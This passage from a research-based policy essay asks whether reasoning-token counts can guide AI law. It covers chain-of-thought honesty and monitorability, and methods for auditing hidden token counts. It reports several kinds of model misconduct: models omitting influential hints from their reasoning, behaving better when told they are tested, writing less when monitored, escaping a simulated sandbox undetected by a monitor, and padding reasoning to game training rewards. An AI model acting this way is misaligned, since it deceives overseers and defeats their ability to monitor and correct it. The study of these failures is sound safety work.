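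## Does longer reasoning make models more honest or easier to oversee?

Even if the length of a model's reasoning says little about whether its answer is right, a law might still favour long reasoning because it makes models more honest or gives an inspector more to read. These claims involve three different properties. Suppose that a bank's chatbot recommends a fund because the bank earns a commission on it. The answer is honest if it doesn't mislead the customer about this. The chain of thought is faithful if it gives the commission as the reason. The chatbot is monitorable if someone who examines its reasoning and its actions can tell what it is doing, which is roughly how UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the term. (UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models before release.)

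A model can have one of these properties without the others. The chatbot could reason openly about the commission and then tell the customer that the fund is simply the best available, in which case its chain would be faithful but its answer dishonest. A chain could also omit many harmless influences and still reveal any serious misconduct. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore treats faithfulness separately and scores chains on legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the chain contains all the reasoning that the answer required).

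### Honest answers

Reasoning before answering seems to make models somewhat more honest. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) tested models on dilemmas in which being honest means losing something. In one, a manager praises you for an analysis that a teammate did, and you will lose a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000 if you correct the mistake. The model had to recommend owning up or keeping quiet, either at once or after deliberating for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences. Models that answered at once favoured honesty about 80% of the time. Deliberation made honest recommendations more likely in all the model families, and longer deliberation generally helped more. In earlier experiments, by contrast, people tended to be more honest under time pressure.

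It is less clear that length matters for the models people use. Most of the models in the experiment were small, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and the main results come from versions without special training in long reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash, the one commercial reasoning model tested, became more honest when it reasoned, but the choice between low, medium and high effort made a negligible difference. The experiment also measured the advice models gave rather than their own conduct, so a model that recommended honesty might still lie about its own work.

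Yuan and colleagues doubt that the arguments in the chains explain the effect. They cut off each chain before it revealed the decision and had another model guess what it would be. The guesses were about 97% accurate for chains that ended in honesty but 53% accurate, close to chance, for chains that ended in deception. Many chains read like balanced lists of pros and cons. Deceptive answers also flipped far more often than honest ones when the researchers reworded the dilemma, sampled another answer or added random noise to the model's internal calculations. On this account, honesty is the models' stable default, and almost any disturbance, including deliberation, tends to return them to it. If that is right, longer reasoning pushes a model towards whatever behaviour its training made most stable, which might not be honesty in a badly trained model.

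Lying can also make a model's reasoning longer. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma, GPT-OSS and Qwen models wrote more reasoning tokens when told to play a liar or a bullshitter, meaning someone who doesn't care what the truth is, than when told to play a truth-teller. The researchers suggest that lying takes extra steps because the model first finds the right answer, then sets it aside and looks for the best wrong one. They had expected bullshitting to take the least reasoning, since a bullshitter needn't keep track of the truth, but it took about as much as lying, and more with Qwen.

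These results are compatible. Deliberating can make a model more honest, even though a model uses more text when told to lie than when telling the truth. An inspector who found an unusually long chain of reasoning in a log couldn't tell from its length whether the model had reasoned toward an honest answer or lied on instruction. The effect of longer reasoning on other kinds of good conduct may also vary by model, as it did with Gema and colleagues' questions about shutdown.

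### The argument for oversight

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint statement by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, UK AISI and elsewhere, argues that models which reason in human language give overseers a rare chance to look for the intent to misbehave. It also calls the method imperfect and possibly fragile. To get from there to "more visible reasoning means more oversight", one has to accept five premises:

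1. The model does the reasoning that matters in the text.
2. The text mentions what actually decided the answer.
3. A longer text makes misconduct easier to detect.
4. The model reasons and acts in the same way whether or not anyone is watching.
5. The people responsible for oversight can read the text.

### Reasoning that never reaches the page

In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues expected the foundations of AI oversight to erode, based on 25 expert interviews. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had anticipated.

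One of these properties is a model's need to write out its reasoning. UK AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without doing so. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only six-minute problems.

This will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better also reason better without a chain of thought, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. It predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. The assumption that the important reasoning happens in the text is therefore getting weaker, but it still holds for elaborate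 misconduct, which takes more reasoning than a model can do silently. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful where the misconduct needs long reasoning or is hard to hide.

Some of the text in a chain also has no effect on the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests this by planting errors in chains and checking whether the model's continuation follows them, and concludes that the chain's role depends on the task's difficulty. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates how much each step of a chain affects the answer. In short arithmetic and logic problems, most of the influence came from the early and middle steps. Steps after a certain point, usually 70 to 85% of the way through the chain, had almost no influence or worked against the answer the model had already reached. If longer chains behave the same way, a monitor that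 reads the last part of one is reading text that did little to produce the answer.

### What chains leave out

The standard test of faithfulness uses planted hints. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When the hint makes a model switch to the suggested answer, it must have influenced the model, so a faithful chain should mention it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test with the same six kinds of hint:

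- an expert's opinion
- a claim that the model had picked this answer before
- a telltale position among the answer options
- an answer key in the question's metadata
- a description of what the automatic grader expects
- an answer obtained through unauthorised access

In Chen and colleagues' test, Claude's chains of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1's 39%. The chains that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so lack of room doesn't explain the omissions.

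One possible explanation is that a model writes more to justify an answer it took from the hint. Another is that harder problems lead models both to write more and to leave the hint unmentioned. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found models easier to monitor on easy tasks than on hard ones, and suggests that a model facing a problem beyond its ability may rely on a hint without explaining how. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) also found that models were less certain of their less faithful answers, although faithfulness wasn't consistently linked to correctness. If difficulty is the cause, shortening the chains wouldn't make them more faithful.

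Young tested 12 open models on 498 questions and found 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. The models disclosed the hint in 39.7 to 89.9% of their cases. These are the three models with the shortest typical chains and the three with the longest:

| Model | Median reasoning tokens | Hints disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 827 | 73.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 951 | 84.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 993 | 39.7% |
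| Qwen3.5-27B | 2,888 | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 3,290 | 81.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 3,818 | 56.9% |

The short-chain models disclosed an average of 66% of hints and the long-chain models 69%, which is no real difference. The kind of hint mattered much more. Models disclosed 79.4% of the hints that involved unauthorised access but only 35.5% of those that appealed to their own earlier answer. Young also cites an experiment on logic puzzles in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

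These rates depend heavily on method. R1 disclosed 74.8% of hints in Young's test, nearly twice the rate in Chen and colleagues' test, perhaps because Young worded the hints more explicitly. Two ways of judging the same set of chains gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. Planted hints are also artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary questions without hints and found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models but still not entirely faithful.

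Chains are especially likely to omit an influence that nobody has told the model to act on. Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, presented the same influence in two ways. For example, a user choosing between airlines might mention in passing that people have criticised one of them for its labour practices, or might instruct the model to decide on that basis and conceal it. When instructed, the model tended to reveal the instruction in its chain, and a monitor, another AI model, detected 60 to 94% of the changed decisions. The passing remark also changed decisions, but detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two of the four kinds of task. On everyday choices such as the airline one, the monitor caught 16% of the changes. When the developer told the model to concentrate on practical factors, which sounds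 like a sensible way to reduce bias, the remark still changed decisions and detection fell to as little as 5%.

All seven models in that experiment ran at high reasoning effort, and the monitor was told which remark to look for. The models would have met a requirement for long reasoning, but the monitor still missed most of the biased decisions in the airline task.

Detection improved when the influence required some reasoning. The researchers broke the fact about the airline into several links scattered through the prompt, which the model had to piece together in its chain. The monitor then caught 51% of the changed decisions, up from 12%. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) also reports failures in tasks where the model needs its chain, so the failures can't all come from chains written to justify an answer the model had already settled on. Reading chains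 is a poor way to detect bias in hiring or lending, which can take effect without any reasoning, but a better way to detect elaborate plans.

### Longer chains and better detection

The best evidence that longer reasoning helps oversight comes from OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., December 2025). It tested how well a monitor could use a model's chain of thought to detect whether a change to the prompt had influenced the model, whether the steps needed for the solution were there, and whether the output had a property such as cheating on the task. The score is roughly the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears, so a monitor that gets 87% right on both scores 0.76. Duzan and Cooper Stickland put the overall result at 0.7 to 0.8, and longer chains tended to score higher.

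Guan and colleagues also describe a tradeoff in which a developer runs a smaller model at high effort instead of a large model at low effort. The developer gets about the same ability and a chain of thought that is easier to monitor, but uses more inference compute in total. This is the most direct argument for treating inference compute as something a law might encourage, since most of the other arguments treat it as a risk.

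UK AISI found another advantage of length, which is that models have difficulty keeping certain content out of their reasoning over tens of thousands of words, even when testers instruct them to. Recent models did this better than earlier ones. UK AISI did not measure how often models leave content out without being instructed to.

The benefit varies. At high effort, Duzan and Cooper Stickland got scores of 0.16, 0.18, 0.49 and 0.81 on the same scale for influences mentioned in passing. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that access to chains often improves monitoring substantially, but that researchers have no clear account of when it will work. Difficulty is a confounder here, as it was for accuracy, because hard questions get the longest chains and *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found monitoring less effective on them.

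No fixed number of tokens makes a chain of thought monitorable. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared three small open models before and after training them to write less. In one test, the prompt revealed the user's opinions, and a monitor had to tell whether they had swayed the model's advice. Chains up to 70% shorter than the original still revealed their influence about as reliably, because one sentence is enough to mention it. In another test, the prompt added a misleading remark to a medical question, and the most heavily shortened chains revealed its influence less often. The loss depended on how much a model's chains had been shortened relative to their usual length. One Olmo model wrote longer chains than one of the Qwen models but scored 0.49 for monitorability, against the Qwen model's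 0.83.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured faithfulness separately, by having other models predict how the tested model would answer a similar question. With the original models, showing the predictors the tested model's reasoning removed 30 to 38% of their mistakes. This benefit usually shrank after the training, but the change correlated much more strongly with how consistently the model answered (0.87) than with how much it wrote (0.46). A model that answers the same question differently on different runs can't be predicted reliably, however much reasoning it writes.

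### Models that suspect a test

Oversight also depends on models behaving the same way when nobody is checking. In 96% of runs in one of UK AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its chain of thought that evaluators were reading it. Both models were right, but their suspicions don't prove that they changed their behaviour. Testers know about these suspicions only because the models wrote them down. *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that much of what researchers know about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, comes from reading chains of thought.

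There is some early evidence that models behave differently when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) describes giving two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one sentence that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. For the older Fable 5.1, the share went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one unusual environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But a model like Fable 5.2 could easily look better than it is in a safety test if it is told that it is being tested.

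According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once it told them that a monitor was watching. Token counts from a test the model has been told about may therefore understate how much it writes in ordinary use, and announcing that the reasoning is monitored could reduce the text that the monitor needs.

Without the chains, monitors would have to judge models by their actions, which is also becoming harder. UK AISI had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a model can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected version, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The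 monitor caught nearly all attempts when escaping required the most complicated actions. The chains are therefore more useful as a second source of evidence than they were a year ago, and UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes reviewing both actions and reasoning as typical practice. But the chains are also becoming less reliable. Google DeepMind says that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, and OpenAI says that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning has fallen significantly.

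### Who gets to read the chain

A model's final answers show less about what influenced it than its reasoning chains do. In Young's hint test, a rough keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of chains but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero, so its answers alone would not have shown that a hint had influenced them.

Most people outside the companies see a model's answer but little of its reasoning. Ansari records that OpenAI gives customers only a summary of the reasoning. Anthropic offers the full text, a summary or nothing, and its Fable and Mythos models show no reasoning by default. Duzan and Cooper Stickland had to test the Claude models on summaries because they couldn't get the full text. *The Inference Gap* calls hidden reasoning a "reasoning opacity gap" and points out that even visible reasoning does not reliably reflect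 how a model reached its answer.

A developer can monitor the full text of its models' reasoning, so longer reasoning may well make the models somewhat easier for it to oversee. Longer reasoning doesn't help a regulator or court that receives only the token count, because any evidence of misconduct is in the text. In the bank's case, the count would be the same whether the chatbot had used its 20,000 tokens to compare funds or to work out how to hide the commission.

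## Whether an outsider can check a reported count

The company that runs a model can see the prompt, the full chain of thought, the answer and the number of tokens in each. The customer usually gets the answer, a summary of the reasoning and a token count on the bill. A regulator sees only what the company or the customer hands over, so without another way to check, it has to rely on the company's count of reasoning tokens.

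*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists three reasons companies hide a model's reasoning: raw reasoning is long and full of false starts, competitors could use it to copy the model, and a company that hides its internal workings can change them without disturbing its customers. The paper assumes that companies will keep hiding the reasoning, so any audit has to work without publishing the text.

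The reported counts are fairly detailed. Ansari describes Anthropic's record for each request, which separately lists input tokens, output tokens, thinking tokens, and tokens written to or read from a cache of text the model has already processed. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, print a similar record from OpenAI's o4-mini. The model answered a 130-token question with 2,950 output tokens, of which 2,624 (89%) were reasoning. The customer could count the 326 visible tokens but had to trust OpenAI's count of the rest.

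Anthropic and Google also attach a cryptographic signature to the reasoning. The signature lets the company recognise its own model's reasoning when a customer sends it back in a later request, but it doesn't let anyone else check the count.

### A miscount that customers noticed

Billing is the closest existing test of whether outsiders can check reported counts. Customers pay OpenAI for reasoning they can't see, so they have a good reason to look for mistakes.

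In July 2026, an OpenAI customer found a large discrepancy between two token counts for the same reply. Ben_B (2026), in *Gpt-5.6*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, describes asking a GPT-5.6 model for a single chess move. OpenAI billed 466,818 output tokens for the four-character reply, but the same record listed only 21,064 reasoning tokens. Over two days, Ben_B paid about $320 for output that should have cost about $36 by the lower count.

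Ben_B and another user worked out a likely cause. The model seemed to produce its reasoning in chunks of about 512 tokens, and the billing system seemed to add the running total again after each chunk, so the excess grew with roughly the square of the reasoning length. By their formula, an answer with 20,000 reasoning tokens would be billed as about 420,000.

They also had good evidence that the lower count was correct. The other user had capped a request at 16,384 tokens, and the model stopped at exactly that number of reasoning tokens, yet the record showed 273,250 output tokens. Ben_B's timings also supported the lower count. If the billed figure for the chess move were correct, the model would have written about 2,000 tokens per second for almost four minutes. By the lower count, all of Ben_B's GPT-5.6 calls ran at 60 to 92 tokens per second.

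In *GPT-5.6 charged me way beyond max possible tokens*, another customer reports paying $250 for 16 million output tokens on a question where the reasoning had stopped at 128,000. OpenAI's staff passed Ben_B's complaint to a specialist team, but the thread shows no confirmed cause or refund. These are customers' reports, and the pattern looks much more like a bug than fraud.

The customers caught the error because two numbers in OpenAI's record contradicted each other. The visible answers also helped, because they were too short to explain the difference. If the reasoning count had been wrong in the same way, only the timing would have revealed the error. Elapsed time can show that a reported count is impossible, though it is a bad measure of how much a model reasoned.

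### Token inflation

The simplest way for a dishonest provider to inflate its counts is to report a number higher than the true one. It could also pad the reasoning with repeated steps or irrelevant text, so that the reported count matches an actual text. Or it could make the model reason at needless length, in which case the model does generate every token billed.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, studied deliberate lengthening of visible answers. They made four open models' answers more than ten times as long on average, while accuracy fell by only 1.88 percentage points. They also developed a test that customers can run from outside, and tried it on 15 third-party services that sell access to GPT models. Seven gave results consistent with deliberate lengthening. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove those services were doing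 it, because nobody outside knows how the services are set up. The test relies on the length of the visible text, so it doesn't cover hidden reasoning.

Counts can be accurate and still misleading, then. An audit that confirms 20,000 tokens leaves open whether the question needed them.

### Auditing reasoning without reading it

Researchers have proposed two main ways of auditing a hidden count. The first, *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), has the provider commit itself to a particular set of reasoning tokens and then reveal a small sample. It works like this:

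1. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks of, say, 512 tokens. Using a model chosen by the auditor, it turns each token and each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A token's embedding and its block's embedding together make up the token's fingerprint.
2. The provider puts each fingerprint through a hash function, which produces a short code that changes completely if the input changes at all. It then hashes the codes in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single code remains. This structure is called a hash tree and the last code is its root. The auditor receives the root.
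3. If a customer asks for an audit, the provider has to produce the fingerprints of some randomly chosen tokens, along with the neighbouring codes on the way up the tree. The auditor recomputes the root from these. If it matches, the tokens belong to the set that the provider committed to.
4. Two small neural networks judge whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. If the scores are too low, the audit moves on to more blocks. If it runs out of blocks without a pass, it flags the provider, and the customer can ask to see the original reasoning.

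The tree lets the auditor check a token without seeing most of the other fingerprints. For a chain of 20,000 tokens, the tree has 15 levels, so each check needs only 15 neighbouring codes. At CoIn's default settings with 512-token blocks, the audit would start with 12 of the 40 blocks and check about 51 tokens in each.

The hash tree catches a provider that simply reports a higher number, since it would have no fingerprints for the missing tokens. The relevance scores are meant to catch padding. CoIn's detection rate reached 94.7% when fake tokens outnumbered real ones three to one, but it was 40.1% when the provider had forged 10% of the tokens. Sun and colleagues point out that a provider has less to gain from a small inflation. That is true of any one bill, but 10% on every bill would add up.

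Honest providers can also fail the relevance checks. The network that compares blocks with the answer recognised 87.9% of genuine samples, and the one that compares tokens with their block recognised 82.9%. Real reasoning contains dead ends, which can look like padding. A false alarm matters more here than in most audits because the protocol then calls for an honest company to disclose the reasoning it wanted to hide. The tests used reasoning from DeepSeek R1, and other models' reasoning may be easier or harder to judge.

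CoIn also needs a provider that cooperates and an auditor that both sides trust. For legal purposes, another gap is that it looks for tokens that shouldn't be in the count. If a law attached duties to long reasoning, a company might prefer to report too few tokens. It could leave part of the reasoning out of the tree, and the remaining tokens would still match the root and look relevant.

The second proposal, PALACE, predicts how long the hidden reasoning should have been. The provider first releases a set of sample prompts with the full reasoning and answers. The auditor uses these to train a small language model, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, to estimate the length of the reasoning from the prompt and answer alone. In training, the model earns a reward of

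max(0, 1 − |predicted length − true length| / true length)

so a perfect guess earns 1, and a guess that is off by 100% or more earns nothing. There are separate add-on modules for different subjects, and a classifier sends each prompt to the right one. A customer then submits a prompt, the answer and the reported count, and the auditor flags the count if it is too far from the prediction.

Wang and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it was within 33% of the true length. The best version for each subject was correct about 88% of the time on general questions, 65% on programming, 64% on mathematics and 60% on medicine. An accurate bill for a mathematics answer would therefore fall outside that margin more than a third of the time. The errors partly cancel out over many requests. With one of the base models, the predicted total for a test set was off by 5 to 8% in three subjects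 and by 17% in medicine. PALACE therefore seems better suited to checking a month's bill than a single answer.

Better training can't remove all of the error in predicting reasoning length, because a model's reasoning length varies across attempts at the same question. In Hassid and colleagues' data, a perfect prediction of DeepSeek R1's average length would have overestimated the length of its shortest chains by almost half.

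PALACE has the advantage of being able to detect counts that are too low as well as too high, but it depends on the provider's sample data being genuine and typical of its service. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues found in *Token Inflation* (May 2026) that providers can defeat audits of this general kind as long as they control the evidence, and called for secure hardware, cryptographic proofs or third-party reruns instead.

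### Tying the count to the computation

Secure hardware can produce evidence that the provider doesn't fully control. Some chips can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The chip computes a hash of the program and signs it with a protected key, a step known as attestation. If the program counts tokens as the model generates them and signs the total, an outsider can check the signature and confirm that the approved program produced the count, without seeing the reasoning. The outsider still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever inspected the program.

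Much of the hardware already exists. Ansari notes that Google and Amazon offer protected computing in their clouds and that Nvidia documents it for its H100 and B200 chips. But none of the four large vendors in Ansari's survey offers attestation to customers who call its models. Attestation also covers only the machines that use it, so if a company attested some requests and served others on ordinary servers, the signed counts would be correct but incomplete.

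A cryptographic proof of inference would remove the need to trust the hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to its model, comparable to the root of a hash tree. For each answer, it produces a proof that this model generated the answer from the given input. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the person checking it learns neither the model's parameters nor the input. Researchers have done this with small models. According to Ansari, proofs for the largest models take orders of magnitude more time and computation than is commercially viable.

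An outside auditor with access to the model could also rerun a sample of requests. Because lengths vary so much between runs, a rerun would confirm an exact count only if the provider had recorded the random choices made in the original run. Otherwise the auditor would have to rerun each request many times and check whether the reported count fell within the usual range.

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents the most complete design so far, a prototype called TokenProv. It covers agents whose requests pass through several companies. The customer signs an authorisation that limits models, tokens and spending. When a request passes from the agent software to a broker, or from the broker to a model provider, both parties sign a record of the handover. An auditor then checks that every request a provider accepted has exactly one receipt, which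 exposes duplicate charges and missing receipts. The provider can show that a receipt's token count is correct through attestation or a cryptographic proof. With proofs, the provider commits to the details of the run when it issues the receipt, but generates the proof, which takes a lot of computation, only if someone audits that request.

This would largely provide a count of compute per task, which none of today's records offer for agents that use several companies' models. The basic version, in which the provider only signs the receipts, also seems to add little overhead. In tests with five models, it kept 94 to 107% of normal throughput and added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request. But a signature shows only who reported a number, not whether it is true. In a separate eight-call test, postponing the proofs cut the delay from 1.2 seconds to under 9 milliseconds, but somebody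 still has to produce them if there is an audit.

TokenProv's guarantees cover only requests that appear in the records the parties submit. That limit is reasonable in a billing dispute, since a provider that hides a request doesn't get paid for it. In a regulatory investigation, however, a broker and a provider might both want to hide a request. Du and colleagues also point out that a correctly billed job can contain unnecessary calls, so even this design doesn't address counts padded with computation that was actually run.

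Cloud companies are another possible source of evidence. Ansari draws on earlier proposals that they should keep records and verify claims for regulators, much as banks do under money-laundering rules. Cloud companies already identify their customers and log requests. They also know how many chips a developer rented and for how long, which gives a regulator an independent check on the developer's total compute. These records can't show how much of that compute went into one answer, and they are less independent when the same company owns the cloud and the model, as Google does with Gemini. The logs may also be deleted quickly. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for it to retain nothing.

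### How ready these methods are

Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI models in use on a four-point scale. These are the ratings for the methods that could help to check a count:

| Method | Rating | Present state |
|---|---|---|
| Token accounting, including reasoning tokens | Currently deployable | All four vendors report counts |
| Attestation by secure hardware | Near-term (2 to 3 years) | Available in clouds, not in model services |
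| Cryptographic proofs of inference | Requires R&D (5 to 10 years) | Works for small models |
| Hardware-backed certificate for each output | Requires R&D (5 to 10 years) | Academic designs only |
| Energy use per request | Speculative | No vendor reports it |

"Currently deployable" means only that at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. Ansari explicitly separates this from whether a regulator could rely on the result. A law could require companies to report reasoning tokens almost immediately, but it would take years before outsiders could verify the reports of a company that wanted to mislead them.

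Ansari separately rates how well each of the 20 methods would hold up against different opponents, including a dishonest deployer, meaning whoever runs the model. Ansari considers deployers at three levels of capability, which makes 60 ratings, and only 11 of them are "adequate". Nine of those are against the least capable deployers. The other two are against medium-capability deployers, for attestation and the signing of agents' tool calls, and the first assumes that vendors will have built attestation into their services.

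Ansari rates 17 of the 20 methods, including token accounting, inadequate against a highly capable, state-level deployer, which can run models on its own machines and write the logs itself. The other three methods, which are attestation, tool-call signing and request rate limits, offer only partial protection. A treaty between governments that distrust each other therefore could not rest on reported token counts.

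All these ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person independently rated the readiness of seven randomly chosen methods, agreeing with Ansari on five and rating the other two one step more cautiously. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without. With seven items, neither figure means much, and the check didn't cover the ratings against different opponents. Still, the order of the methods is hard to dispute, because companies already report token counts, none of the four offers attested ones, and proofs are still far too slow for large models.

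### Privacy and private machines

A token count alone reveals little about a user, but it is nearly impossible to check. Most ways of checking it require disclosing more. Even with CoIn's small samples, a language model that its developers asked to reconstruct the reasoning from the exposed fingerprints and tokens recovered much of the meaning, though not the wording. That could be a problem if the reasoning was about a patient's symptoms or a client's legal trouble.

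Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to surveillance of communications, and considers it unsettled whether privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR would allow enough monitoring for effective enforcement. Attestation has a privacy advantage because the protected program could release only a signed count. Several countries' laws may apply at once, since a user in one country can send a request to a company based in a second, which processes it in a third.

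Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. People who run such a model on their own computers can see the whole chain of thought and count every token, but no provider keeps a log or sends a bill. They can also change the software that does the counting. Some networks split a single request among volunteers' machines in different places, so each operator may hold only a fragment of the record. For private machines, Ansari proposes regulating the chips as a fallback. That might limit how much reasoning their owners can do in total, but it wouldn't give a court or a regulator the count for any particular answer.

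## What happens when reasoning length becomes a target

Even if every company reported its token counts truthfully, a rule based on them could fail, because companies control how long their models reason and the rule would give them a motive to change it. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes him, a pattern found in data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it".

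*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimisation destroying the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. In the regressional kind, this happens without anyone cheating. A basketball team that picks players by height alone will get some tall players who aren't very good, because height is imperfectly correlated with skill. In the adversarial kind, someone whose goals differ from the regulator's manipulates the proxy, like a player who wears thick soles to the trials. The relationship can also break down at extreme values, or because of something the regulator does.

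Suppose an inspector assumes the longest reasoning chains in an old log are the most careful. Differences in question difficulty will mislead the inspector, as in the earlier invented example, but comparing answers to the same question would remove much of that error. This correction stops working once companies know that length counts, because they can change the length without changing anything else.

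How much harm a target does depends on the gap between the measure and the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that if very large gaps are common enough, pushing the measure further becomes useless or harmful. Reasoning length looks like a bad case. Useful reasoning about a question runs out at some point, but a model can write filler until it reaches its token limit, so the longest reasoning would probably be mostly filler.

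### How easy length is to steer

Researchers can train a model to reason for a requested number of tokens. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added a sentence such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to mathematics problems and used reinforcement learning, in which a formula scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The score was

(1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |requested tokens − actual tokens|

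Missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowered the model's reward by 0.3 points. After 700 training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters came within about 3% of the requested length on mathematics problems. Its accuracy was about 1% below that of the same model trained without length control. On other subjects, it missed the requested length by 20 to 40%. The requested lengths in training went up to only 4,000 tokens, so the experiment doesn't establish the same precision for very long chains. Aggarwal and Welleck point out that their formula trains the model to reach the target even when it could answer correctly in fewer tokens.

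A provider can meet a minimum reasoning length without any training. The s1 experiment lengthened reasoning by inserting the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop too soon. Aggarwal and Welleck found that this method made answers much less accurate, but the token count would still satisfy the rule.

### Rules that reward long reasoning

Training can lengthen a model's answers even when nobody wants it to. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traced one cause to GRPO, a widely used training method that DeepSeek used for its early reasoning model R1-Zero. GRPO samples several answers to each question and gives each one an "advantage", which is positive if the answer scored above the group's average and negative if below. It then divides the advantage by the number of tokens in the answer.

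That division weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, training pushes down each token by 0.001 in an answer of 1,000 tokens, but by only 0.0001 in an answer of 10,000. Training pushes the tokens of right answers up instead, and it pushes harder on each token when the answer is short. The model therefore learns to write shorter answers when it is right and longer ones when it is wrong. This might be one reason the longest answers in Hassid and colleagues' data were wrong so often.

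When Liu and colleagues removed the division by length, along with another adjustment, wrong answers became much shorter and accuracy held up. Answers still grew longer as the model's scores improved, so not all of the growth was an artefact. Liu and colleagues found the same division in five popular open-source training programs that use a different method. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also traces the longer wrong answers to the training formula, and notes that people often take them as a sign that the model is learning to reason. A law that gave credit for long reasoning would have rewarded this flaw, and a company that fixed it would have lost credit.

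When developers reward length on purpose, models pad their reasoning. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a Llama model with 8 billion parameters began to repeat itself on hard questions instead of learning to solve them. The pressure to write more was strongest when the model was getting few questions right. A penalty for repetition shortened the reasoning and improved the results. The developers of *Gazal-R1* (2025), a medical model, saw the same repetition and added a similar penalty. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says that models most often game their training by exploiting writing style, especially length. It also describes "stalling tokens", which are repetitive thoughts and useless rounds of self-correction.

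*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a counterexample, a model that earned a bonus for writing at least three lines of reasoning, whether or not its answer was right. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, it wrote 6.1 lines on average. Right answers had more lines than wrong ones (6.5 against 5.5), and a larger share of those lines contained arithmetic, which is the opposite of what padding would produce. But a three-line minimum puts little pressure on a model that averages about six. A legal minimum set that low would change almost nothing, and a higher one would create the pressure that led to repetition in the other experiments.

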